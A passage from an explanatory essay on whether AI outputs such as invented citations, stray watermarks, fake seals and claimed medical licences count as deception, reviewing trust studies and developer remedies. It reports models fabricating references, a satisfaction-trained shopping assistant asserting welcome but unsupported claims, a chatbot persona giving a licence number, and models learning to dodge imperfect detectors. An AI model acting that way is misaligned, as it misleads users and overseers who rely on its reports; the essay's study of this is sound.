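In Naboulsi's study, fabrication rose most during supervised fine-tuning, which involves no rewards. This counts against reward hacking as the explanation, but it counts less against the view that fabrication has a misleading function, because other kinds of selection can also give a trait a function. If the people who chose the training examples kept answers with invented references because the references looked genuine, then the model invents references partly because such references misled those people.

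A further experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how researchers could tell a function from a by-product. They had found that training a model with an imperfect reward taught it to win approval for wrong answers. They then trained with a reward that depended only on whether the answers were correct. Accuracy improved, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to choose "unsure". This suggests that the model trained with the imperfect reward had learned to defend wrong answers because doing so won evaluators' approval.

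For references, researchers could train three copies of a model, each on ratings from a different group of people. The first group would rate answers as usual. The second would see the result of a catalogue search beside each reference. The third would know that many references were invented, but not which ones. If invented references became more common only with the first group, the cause would be that those raters believed them. If they increased just as much with the third group, the raters probably liked the look of references whether or not they believed them. An increase with all three groups would suggest that the model was learning the format or complying with requests. Until someone runs this experiment, it is safer to assume that false references are a by-product of those two processes, which can explain most of what Naboulsi found.

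### Indifference to truth

A speaker may also not care whether a claim is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this bullshit in his essay *On Bullshit* (1986). Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, a bullshitter says whatever suits their purpose. In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied the idea to chatbots. They distinguish soft bullshit, which only shows indifference to the truth, from hard bullshit, which is also meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's purpose.

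Soft bullshit requires no intention to mislead, so it fits *Reference* well. Even if the article had turned out to exist, a reference the chatbot put together in the same way would still have been bullshit. The reader would probably have assumed that the article was the source of the advice, which would have been false whether or not the article existed.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured indifference by comparing what a model says with what it seems to believe. To estimate its belief, they asked it a multiple-choice question and recorded *p*, the probability it gave to a statement's being true. They then recorded its explicit claim, *y*, as 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is

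BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. Suppose that a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If it asserts the two likely statements and denies the others, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it does the opposite, r is −1 and the index is again 0, since a consistent liar follows the truth closely. If it asserts one likely and one unlikely statement and denies the other two, r is 0 and the index is 1.

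Liang and colleagues used the index to study the effects of training a model for user satisfaction. Their model acted as a shopping assistant for customers who could see only prices and wanted a product with a certain feature. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. The table shows how often a small model, Llama-3-8b, claimed that this product had the feature.

| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
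|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly lost its commitment to reporting the truth, rather than become confused about it.

"Indifference" may not be quite the right word, because after training, most of the assistant's false claims were ones a customer would like to hear. An assistant that said yes to nearly everything would score about the same as one that answered at random, so the index does not distinguish a sales pitch from indifference to the truth. The estimate of belief is also open to the objection that a model's beliefs change with the prompt, so its answer to a multiple-choice question may not show what it believes when responding to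 a customer.

The middle row of the table is the most relevant to *Reference*, since the assistant had no information and usually gave the welcome answer anyway. But the experiment did not involve references, and the models trained for it were small and are now old. Liang and colleagues also had an AI judge look for unverified claims, which rose by 55.6% in the shopping task and by about 9.4% in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. Human labellers hardly agreed about what counted as bullshit, so these figures deserve less weight than the table.

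Chen and colleagues treat bullshit as deception only if the speaker reliably gains from the false beliefs. If the gains are accidental, they call it only indifference. The shopping assistant probably meets their stricter condition, because its training rewarded satisfied customers and false claims about the product helped satisfy them.

### Negligent falsehoods

A careless falsehood can be blameworthy whether or not it deceives anyone. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are false statements that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. This category is broader than lying and easier to assess, because an evaluator does not have to establish what the system believed or intended.

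What counts as negligent will therefore change with the technology. An invented citation is hard to excuse when the chatbot could have searched for the article's title first. It is easier to excuse when the chatbot has no search tool, though still not fully excusable. When Agrawal and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly whether works existed, its answers distinguished real titles from invented ones fairly well. So even in 2023, developers could have prompted a model to check its own references before anyone saw them.

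A stopped clock is better described as a case of negligence than of deception, because a manager who leaves it uncovered for a month may be at fault even though the clock is not. Likewise, if we call a false reference negligent, we have to ask what the model's developer could reasonably have done about it.

### The reasonable consumer

Consumer law often leaves intent out as well. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) defines a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something material. Information is material if it is likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled.

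There are practical reasons for this. A customer who buys the wrong vitamins loses the same money whether the label was a fraud or a mistake. Evidence of intent is mostly inside the company, where a regulator may struggle to find it. An order to stop making a claim is also fair even to a company that misled people by accident. A prison sentence would not be, and criminal fraud generally does require intent.

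The word "reasonably" protects companies from strange interpretations. The FTC repeats an old example in which a few people believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Their mistake is no reason to stop an American bakery from selling it. Context matters for the same reason. A reasonable person relies on a station clock but not on the watches in a jeweller's window, which often show about ten past ten.

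A company can be liable for a claim if one of its reasonable meanings is false, and small print may not be enough to correct that meaning. In the Getty case, Mrs Justice Smith applied a similar test when she considered how the average consumer would understand a watermark. Like her ruling, an FTC finding of deception concerns a company's conduct, so it would not show that a model had deceived anyone.

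### Judging the four cases

| | Pattern of false beliefs | Gain for the sender | Misleading function | Likely to mislead a reasonable consumer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reference* | Yes, if the chatbot does it often | Not shown | Undecided | Probably |
| *Watermark* | Perhaps | No | No | Perhaps |
| *Doctor* | Yes, if the chatbot does it often | Perhaps, for the company | Undecided | Yes, unless the user is clearly playing |
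| *Letter* | Depends on how people use it | Only for a user who passes it off as real | Depends on why the user wanted it | Fits poorly |

*Reference* is a clearer case of negligent falsehood than of deception, and it is probably also soft bullshit. Both judgments hold regardless of how the model came to produce citations. The case for deception under the FTC's standard is stronger because the advice concerns health, which the FTC treats as material. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes might not protect the company, because a reasonable user could take it to mean that the advice may be wrong and still expect the cited article to exist.

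The mark in *Watermark* partially copies a real one, as the hoverfly's stripes do, but resemblance alone doesn't make it deceptive. The generator produces the banner because it learned what stadium photographs look like, and the banner makes the picture less useful to everyone involved. It might still count as deception under Park and colleagues' definition, since the generator was trained to imitate and some users may regularly draw false conclusions about licensing. That seems a good reason to think the definition is too broad.

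In *Doctor*, training may not be the only selection process. On a platform where users choose among characters, popular characters have more conversations, and people who create characters may copy them. If characters who claim to hold a licence become popular because users take them for physicians, those claims could acquire the function of misleading, even if nobody who wrote a profile meant to fool anyone. The claims have no such function if users just enjoy a convincing story. "Emilie" was popular, but that fits either explanation. The FTC's standard is easier to apply. When a company aims a product at a particular group, such as sick people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Someone with a real rash who asks whether the doctor is licensed, and is given a licence number, could quite reasonably believe the answer.

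The seal in *Letter* gets its function from the person who asked for it, much as a screwdriver gets its function from its designer. The seal is there to mislead if the user wants to convince a school, but not if the user wants a film prop, even though the two pictures may be identical. Someone who later takes the prop for a real letter has made an error, like the monkey who saw a leopard in a bush. In this case, a function-based definition therefore still depends on the user's intention, though not on the model's. The FTC's test fits poorly because the user knows that the letter is false and the school is not buying anything.

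## What do readers infer from a citation, seal or credential?

Whether a false mark misleads people depends on what they believe when they see it. In the Getty case, Mrs Justice Smith had to reason about those beliefs without a survey of users. Researchers have since learned a fair amount about how people react to citations, but most of their experiments measure trust in an answer rather than specific beliefs about the source.

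### None, one or five citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, paid 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers' website cut them to at most three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see no citations, one or five. The citations were bracketed numbers that showed a web address when participants hovered over them. In the "valid" condition, the addresses were the top Google results for the text of the answer. In the "random" condition, they came from other participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might have cited a page about mortgages.

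| Citations | Average trust | Answers rated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

One citation raised trust, but five raised it no further. The analysis treats the 3,040 ratings as independent even though each person gave about ten, so the differences are less certain than the paper's statistics suggest.

Participants trusted answers with random citations less than those with valid ones. In a regression that adjusted for age, education and similar factors, adding citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but making them random lowered it by 0.27, so answers with random citations scored about 0.13 points higher than answers with none. According to the paper's abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the regression does not test this difference directly, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

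The lower trust in answers with random citations is also puzzling, because participants could not tell the two kinds of citation apart without hovering over them. They hovered over citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%. For those answers alone to lower the average by 0.27 points, trust in them would have had to fall by about 2.7 points. But answers whose random citations people checked averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. Most of the 0.27-point gap probably comes from chance differences between the people in the two groups.

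Readers who don't check citations can't tell a random one from a valid one, so any trust it adds cannot depend on the source. The benefit of a random citation seems to disappear among readers who do check, since the 7.55 for answers with random citations is not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Ding and colleagues also found that people who checked citations trusted the answers less. They had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone involves not monitoring them. But the doubt may well have prompted the checking.

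In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment, in which 4,927 US adults rated Google's AI answers to nine questions on topics such as vaccines and gun control. References raised trust by only 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Replacing a link with a broken or irrelevant one made no detectable difference, even though people spent about six seconds longer on each answer when it had references. However, Li and Aral replaced only one link per answer, so their result shows that people overlook one bad reference among good ones, but not that they trust an answer whose references are all bad.

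Both experiments date from spring 2024, and people may have become more wary of chatbots' references since then.

### How often readers look

Checking is rare outside experiments too. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. About 1% of visits to a results page with an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary, led to a click on a source cited in the summary. The true figure may be a little higher, because the study counted only clicks on the first three sources, and only when the click was the user's next step. Many of these people may also have had no reason to check a source, for example if they only wanted to know how long to boil an egg.

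People check references more when their task is to judge accuracy, but still not often. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine chatbots. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction ratings were still mostly above 4 out of 5. The percentages are rough because the study had only 12 participants.

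Experts don't always check references either. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not thoroughly check references, and 24 had never suspected a fake one in a submission. Of 94 authors, 39 copied reference entries into their papers without checking them.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes participants who highly trusted a chatbot and either didn't check its answers or asked the same chatbot to confirm them. Asking again may expose some invented references, as Agrawal and colleagues' direct questions did, but it is not an independent check.

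Readers benefit from citations that are easy to inspect. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened a small window showing the analysis behind a chatbot's claim about data. Participants rated incorrect claims as less accurate with these citations than with computer code or no explanation. An invented reference is much harder to inspect, because the reader has to search for the article and then decide whether failing to find it means that it does not exist.

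### Do more citations win votes?

Search Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots with web search and vote for the better answer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed more than 12,000 votes and found that users tended to prefer the answer with more citations. For about 800 conversations, they had a language model judge whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Both supporting citations (coefficient 0.29) and irrelevant ones (0.27) were associated with winning votes. On the study's normalised scale, a one-unit advantage in either kind would give an otherwise evenly matched answer about 57% of the votes. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with winning.

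These are correlations, so people may have preferred the answers with more citations because those answers were better in other ways. Votes also don't show what people believed about the citations. Someone may prefer an answer with eight links because they want to read further, without assuming that all eight support it.

Researchers who could open the sources voted differently. *SciArena* (2025) reports that researchers comparing answers about scientific literature clearly preferred relevant, correctly placed citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), Hou, Daumé and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons, adjusting for answer length and content. Increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points.

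Despite this contrast, the number of citations may influence experts too. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that on another platform, ScienceArena, the number of citations had an "almost decisive effect" on votes for literature reviews when the counts clearly differed. This may be partly because finding sources is much of the point of a literature review.

### Titles, expert approval and seals

*The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with participants from 27 countries in which adding "Dr." or "MD" to a poster's display name made medical posts on X seem more credible. The two titles worked equally well. The posters were presented as people, so the experiment does not show how people respond when a chatbot calls itself a doctor.

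*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) comes closer to the invented *Doctor* case. The researchers showed 1,502 US adults the same health advice, attributed to a licensed human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People found the advice more credible when they thought it came from the human nurse, so a chatbot that convinces a user that a licensed human is answering probably gains some credibility. But whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much as its source, and sometimes more. The researchers also excluded anyone who could not correctly name the source, so their results describe only people who had noticed it.

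Readers may also infer that an expert approved an AI's answer, though the evidence on this is indirect. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that people rated medical advice labelled "human" as more reliable than advice labelled "AI" or "human + AI", with no difference between the last two. A notice that a doctor had approved the finished answer might make it seem more reliable than the "human + AI" label did, because readers would know what the human had done.

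None of these experiments tested a seal, a logo, a drawn signature, a licence number or a provenance label, and these marks may not affect readers the way citations do. A reader of the invented *Letter* sees the seal at once and has no link to click. Many people have also learned to associate seals with official approval, but they may see a bracketed number as just formatting.

### Disclaimers

A general warning may not undo what a false mark leads people to believe. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed the evidence and distinguished three things a warning might change: whether people suspect an error, whether they check, and whether they act on the answer. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures reviewed. In one randomised trial, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far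 medical students followed its diagnostic advice.

People can become more suspicious of AI in general and still believe what it tells them. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Blanchard and colleagues had participants read a misleading article about trickle-down economics. Discrediting AI as a source beforehand lowered participants' trust in AI but did not reduce the article's influence on their reasoning.

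A warning can also make people too cautious. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment with 400 people in which a permanent disclaimer and two other measures reduced overreliance on a chatbot in at least some conditions. The measures generally did not help people tell good advice from bad.

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about 15 medical chatbot answers, some with disclaimers. The disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. Accuracy and tone also varied between answers, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the disclaimers.

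Specific warnings look more promising. In one experiment in the review, telling people where an AI system tends to fail helped them find its errors. By analogy, a warning such as "This chatbot cannot search for articles, so this reference may not exist" might do more than a general one at the bottom of the page. Blanchard and colleagues note that nobody has studied whether users see citations and disclaimers from such chatbots as credible or as manipulative tactics.

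### One reference, several beliefs

A reader who trusts an answer more because it has a reference may have inferred any of several things from that reference. The table compares the valid citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment with the invented article in *Reference*.

| What the reader may believe | Ding and colleagues' valid citations | *Reference* | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists | True | False | Could a librarian find this source? |
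| It supports the claim | Unclear | False | Does the source say what the answer says? |
| The system read it | False | False | Did the chatbot consult the source before answering? |
| An expert approved the answer | False | False | Did an expert check this answer before you saw it? |

Even the valid citations could mislead people, because the website searched for them only after GPT-4 had written its answer. Anyone who thought the answer came from those pages was wrong. The trust ratings don't show how many participants made this mistake. Li and Aral asked more detailed questions, about whether each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, but those responses don't show where people thought the answer came from either.

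A study of false marks should therefore ask about each belief separately. Ideally, each group of readers would get only one question, because asking whether a source exists suggests that it might not. Readers should also be able to answer "I don't know", because someone who has never thought about whether the chatbot read the article has no false belief about it.

Readers may infer different things from other marks. Someone who sees the seal in *Letter* may believe that the housing office uses that seal, that the office issued this letter, or that the tenancy is real. The user in *Doctor* may believe that a human is answering, that the human has a licence, or that the licence is still valid.

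### Measuring the difference a mark makes

A simple measure of how much a mark misleads people is

effect of the mark = share with the false belief when the mark is present − share with it when the mark is absent

Suppose researchers show one group the advice about magnesium with the invented reference, and another group the advice alone. They ask both whether the chatbot consulted a published article before answering, which it did not. If 60% of the first group and 25% of the second say yes, the effect is

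60 − 25 = 35 percentage points

The subtraction matters because a quarter of readers would have been wrong anyway. The question must also make sense to both groups. "Does the cited article exist?" would not work because the second group has seen no citation.

Now suppose that a tenth of the first group look for the article, fail to find it, and become no more likely to hold the false belief than people who never saw the reference. The share who hold it falls to

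0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 25 = 56.5%

and the effect to 31.5 points. If only 1% checked, as with the sources in AI Overviews, it would be about 34.7 points.

This assumes that people who check are otherwise like everyone else. If they are more sceptical, checking helps less, because fewer of them would have held the false belief without checking. If only 30% of them would have held it, checking lowers the effect by only half a point, to 34.5. But someone who discovers that the article doesn't exist may stop believing that the chatbot consults anything. If none of the checkers held the false belief afterwards, the effect would be 29 points.

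The groups also have to be large enough to give a precise estimate. With 200 people in each, the 95% confidence interval around 35 points would run from about 26 to 44. To test a disclaimer, researchers could repeat the experiment with it shown to both groups and see whether the effect shrinks.

### Whose beliefs should count?

An average can hide a minority who are badly misled. An average effect of 35 points could mean 25 points for four-fifths of readers and 75 for the rest. Such differences are plausible, since Li and Aral found that references raised trust more among people without a college degree. But it can be hard to guess who is most at risk. In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, people who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent.

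The average member of the public is the easiest person to study, but may never see the citation, seal or credential in question. For "Emilie", the Character.AI psychiatrist, the people who matter most are those who search the site for a psychiatrist, some of whom may be ill. Healthy volunteers rating an invented conversation could react quite differently. Likewise, a study of references in a legal research tool should recruit lawyers.

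One could instead judge a mark by its effect on the most vulnerable reader. This standard is attractive when a mistake could be dangerous and the company can foresee that vulnerable people will use the product. It is too strict as a general rule because almost any mark will mislead somebody, which is partly why consumer law uses a reasonable-person standard. A good compromise would be to judge a mark mainly by its effect on likely readers, and to report separate results for any group the company can expect to reach that has more to lose.

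The likely reader is sometimes someone other than the person using the AI system. To find out whether the seal in *Letter* misleads anyone, researchers would have to show the letter to people who might receive one like it, such as a school secretary checking a family's address.

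## Can false marks be trained or designed away?

Few readers check citations, and general warnings do little to change what they believe, so preventing false marks is mostly up to developers. Two developers have published rules for how their models should behave.

### What the written rules require

OpenAI reorganised its rules, the Model Spec, around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. That wording compares the answer with the model's own situation, regardless of the model's aim or the reader's belief. In the invented *Reference* case, the chatbot presents an article as support for its advice without having consulted any. It has misdescribed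 what it did, even if it was not trying to persuade anyone and the user never noticed the reference.

Two of the Spec's other values concern the effects of a model's actions. Minimising harm includes accounting for foreseeable consequences, and care includes doing work that people can rely on. A model could therefore fall short of the Spec through carelessness alone.

Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, is closer to an intent-based rule. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone, including by intentionally creating false impressions with technically true statements. Giving a false reference that Claude believed was real would not break that rule, but it might break the requirement that Claude be calibrated, or no more confident than its evidence allows. The constitution exempts role-play set up by the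 user, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. That would rule out the answer in *Doctor* if the question was sincere.

Publishing a rule does not make a model follow it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged its current models do not yet fully meet the new Model Spec. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so the rewording alone probably won't change much.

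### Rewarding "I don't know"

Scoring that gives nothing for an admission of ignorance encourages guessing, so an obvious remedy is to reward abstention. Suppose that a correct reference earns 1 point, a false one earns 0, and "I have no source" earns *a*. If *p* is the chance that a guess is right, the model does better to abstain when

p < a

With *a* at 0.5, the model will offer references that are 40% likely to be false. To limit that risk to 5%, *a* has to be 0.95, but the model will then withhold references that are 90% likely to be real. No value of *a* avoids this trade-off, and a developer can only improve it by making the model better at telling real references from false ones.

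Other training can also undo the gain. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, cite AbstentionBench, a set of more than 35,000 unanswerable questions on which further training in reasoning made models about 24% worse at abstaining. They also cite a medical study in which an explicit option to abstain helped a good deal, while a larger model or a cleverer prompt made almost no difference. Developers may therefore gain more by adding "no source found" to the permitted answers than by writing a longer instruction about honesty.

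### Penalising references that fail a lookup

A developer could instead search a catalogue for each reference during training, reward those that exist and penalise those that don't. This would remove the incentive to invent articles, but it would create other bad incentives. A chatbot might learn to cite the same well-known sleep textbook after every piece of advice about sleep, because the textbook exists and earns the full reward whether or not it supports the advice. The chatbot might also learn to avoid citing real theses and reports, because catalogues omit many of them.

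The same problem arises with any imperfect detector. Suppose a model invents 100 references and a detector catches 80. If developers penalise those 80, the model may stop inventing references, or it may stop inventing only the kinds that the detector catches. The detector would find no invented references in either case. With more training, the model might invent more of the kinds that the detector misses, because they receive the same reward as real references. Developers can tell the two outcomes apart only with a check that wasn't used in training, such as having a librarian look up a random sample by hand.

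It would be better to reward a model for citing works that both exist and support its claims, but a person or another model would have to read those works. Researchers have found that AI judges favor scholarly-looking answers, and a language model checking citations may be swayed in the same way.

### Teaching a model where it learned something

A model usually learns a fact without learning which document it came from. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to teach both to a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B. They gave every document in a collection a unique title and trained the model on the documents with the title at the end of each passage. This hardly worked, and on questions about scientific papers, only 2.4% of the model's citations named the right paper.

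They then used language models to write practice material from the documents. In some exercises, the model being trained had to state what a named document contained. In others, it had to answer using passages from several documents and cite each by title. With this material, the share of correct citations on the same questions rose to 32.6%.

Huang and colleagues also restricted the model to titles on a fixed list, so it could not invent a source. About two-thirds of its citations were still wrong, so checking only that a source exists can miss many errors. The true share may be a little lower, because they counted a citation as correct only if it named the paper the question came from, and another paper might also have supported the answer. GPT-4.1, which had neither the training nor the restriction, scored 93.0 out of 100 for accuracy on these questions, but none of its citations was correct.

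Repetition alone taught the model to match titles to texts, but not to cite them as sources for its answers. In a test with fictional documents, extra passes through the text raised the share of documents it could name from their full text from 27.0% to 74.6%, but its success rate at naming the source of an answer it had just given fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With the practice material, the first rate was 95.2% and the second was 54.2%. The practice material for the main experiment was about seven times as long as the original documents, which might be practical for a company's own archive but hardly for the whole web.

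A model can also label a statement as coming from memory. *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that either quotes a document it has received or writes out what it remembers and adds a confidence score. To produce training examples, the researchers had the model write several passages from memory and set the score to the fraction that contained the right answer, so seven out of ten gave 0.7. A label like this would be a more accurate mark than the reference in *Reference*, because the user would know that the advice wasn't based on an article.

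After discarding examples with wrong answers or unfaithful citations, Shen and colleagues chose among the rest partly by how convincing the references sounded, judged by qualities such as formal tone and richness of evidence. But if the earlier filter misses any errors, the training will favour the most persuasive ones.

### Reporting faults, and how far honesty carries over

Developers can also train a model to follow its answer with a separate report of anything it did wrong, and reward the report only for accuracy. Admitting that it invented a reference then doesn't reduce the model's reward. This works only for faults the model can recognise. If it has no information about whether an article exists, it can honestly report only that it did not check, though even that would help the user in *Reference*. A model might also learn to admit inventing everything, so developers would have to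 penalise false confessions as well as false denials.

It is unclear how far training in one kind of honesty carries over to others. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied a related question with older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour in one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

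Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These findings are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that narrow training can improve a score and little else. Neither finding is specific to citations, but penalising a chatbot for inventing journal articles may not stop it from inventing court cases or medical licence numbers. One could test this by training a model only against inventing references and then asking it, in the role of a physician, whether it is licensed. Explaining to a model why readers rely on marks of authority might carry over better than giving it a list of forbidden outputs, if the findings on advice about dilemmas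 are a good guide.

### Copying the reference from a database

Software around a model can prevent some errors that training only makes rarer. Szeider built a tool that connects a chatbot to DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The chatbot searches DBLP and chooses an entry by its identifying key. The software then fetches the record and writes it straight to the user's file. The text of the reference never passes through the model, so it can't change an unfamiliar surname or make up a page number.

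Szeider tested the tool with 104 deliberately vague requests, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and repeated the experiment three times. He compared the tool with ordinary web search and with a version in which the model searched DBLP but wrote the references itself.

| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes the reference | DBLP, software copies the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
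| Fully correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Missing details or authors | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| False details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

Access to the database removed the false details, and copying removed the omissions. Neither did much about wrong papers, because a request like "Chaki ieee25" can match several. In ordinary use, the chatbot could ask which one the user meant. The test also favoured the tool because all 104 papers were in DBLP, so it didn't cover requests for papers that aren't there.

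Copying also makes some errors harder to notice, because a reference to the wrong paper with perfect details will not alert a careful reader as a garbled one may. If the chatbot in *Reference* had used such a tool, it might have cited a real article on magnesium and muscle cramps. The user could then have looked up the title and found it, without checking whether the article supported the claim.

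### Checking and repairing afterwards

Another approach is to correct references after the model writes them. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this with the 931 papers for which search-enabled models had produced fully correct entries only 50.9% of the time. For each paper, they gave the model its original entry and a record fetched from a database, and told it to prefer the database's details if the titles matched. The share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%.

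When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could consult the database while they were still searching and writing, they introduced errors into 4.8% of the details they had previously got right. The rate was only 0.8% when all three models revised a finished entry as a separate task.

Revision worked best on small errors. It fully corrected 57.9% of the entries with one or two wrong details. Only 14 entries had taken several details from a different paper, and revision fixed two of them.

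The 78.3% figure may be higher than ordinary users would get. The lookup appears to have started from the web address or DOI in the researchers' record of each paper, and a user who remembers only a title would have neither. The lookup tool also supplied much of the answer key, so an entry copied from the tool had a good chance of being marked correct.

Web links are easier to test because software can try to open them. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks whether a link works and, if not, whether the Wayback Machine has a copy. The models answered 435 questions and could replace bad links before finishing each answer.

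| Links that did not work | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

These figures leave out the 10% to 20% of links that the tool could not classify, often because a site blocked automated visits or required payment. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these links in a real browser and found that 89% were live or merely blocked. Their breakdown of all the links GPT-5.1 proposed also lists 1.8% as probably invented, perhaps because it includes links that the model later withdrew.

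The tool helps only if the model acts on the result. A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 48 invented links survived up to 14 rounds of correction. Software that deleted flagged links automatically would not depend on the model, but it would also delete links to some real pages, and the reader would see a claim with no source.

### Requiring a "not found" answer

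A model may invent an identifier because the software requires one. If a tool opens papers only by DOI, a model that knows the title but not the DOI has to supply something, and an invented DOI looks just like a real one. Fischer and colleagues therefore designed Munin, a research assistant that searches a laboratory's own collection of papers, to accept titles as well. When a record lacks authors, Munin marks them as unknown, because a model may fail to recognize a blank field as missing information. Its reading tool must quote the sentence that supports an answer or return "not found".

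In October 2026 they reported how Munin, which could search the web, responded to 100 papers that do not exist. They described 20 by title and claim and gave only a false DOI for the other 80. They ran Munin with three models. With Qwen3.8 it correctly refused all 100, and with Qwen3.6 it refused 98. With gpt-oss-20b it refused at least 72, and in 20 other cases it searched for a while and then stopped without answering.

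None of the 300 responses cited a paper from the laboratory's collection in place of the missing one, but this check would not have counted an invented DOI that matched nothing in the collection. The automatic scoring marked six responses as possible fabrications. Fischer and colleagues report this test only for the complete system, so it does not show how many of the false papers the same models would have recognised alone.

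In a second experiment, which used real papers, Fischer and colleagues asked Munin 50 questions twice without web access, once with the source papers in its collection and once with them removed. Of the questions it had answered correctly with the sources present, Munin declined 80% to 89% after they were removed, depending on the model. But it also declined 30% to 42% of all 50 questions when the sources were present. A researcher who gets "not found" that often may go back to a chatbot that always answers.

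Simpler systems can be much worse in this respect. When Fischer and colleagues only pasted the five best search results into the prompt, Qwen3.8 declined to answer half of a larger set of 199 questions and answered 21.1% correctly, compared with 38.7% without any documents. The right paper was always in the collection but often not among the five results, and the model seems to have declined because it was missing. The full version of Munin, which can search again and open whole papers, answered 87.4% correctly.

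A quotation doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim either. In a separate check, about 9% of the reading tool's positive answers quoted a real sentence but misinterpreted it. Fischer and colleagues describe a worse case. The model supplies the DOI of a different real paper, Munin quotes that paper accurately, and every check passes. They reduce this risk by recording any DOI that appeared in neither the user's question nor an earlier search result. Munin also flags cited papers that its searches never returned, which tests whether the system consulted a source as well as whether the source exists.

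### Watermarks, seals and licence numbers

Removing marked pictures from the training data can stop a model from adding marks that nobody requested. In the Getty case, the judge inferred that this was why 2,600 attempts to produce a watermark with Stability's later models failed. But removing a picture also removes everything else the model could have learned from it. If most of the available photographs of stadiums are watermarked library previews, a model trained without them may draw stadiums badly unless the developer buys clean copies. A filter may also miss a small agency's mark if nobody thought to look for it.

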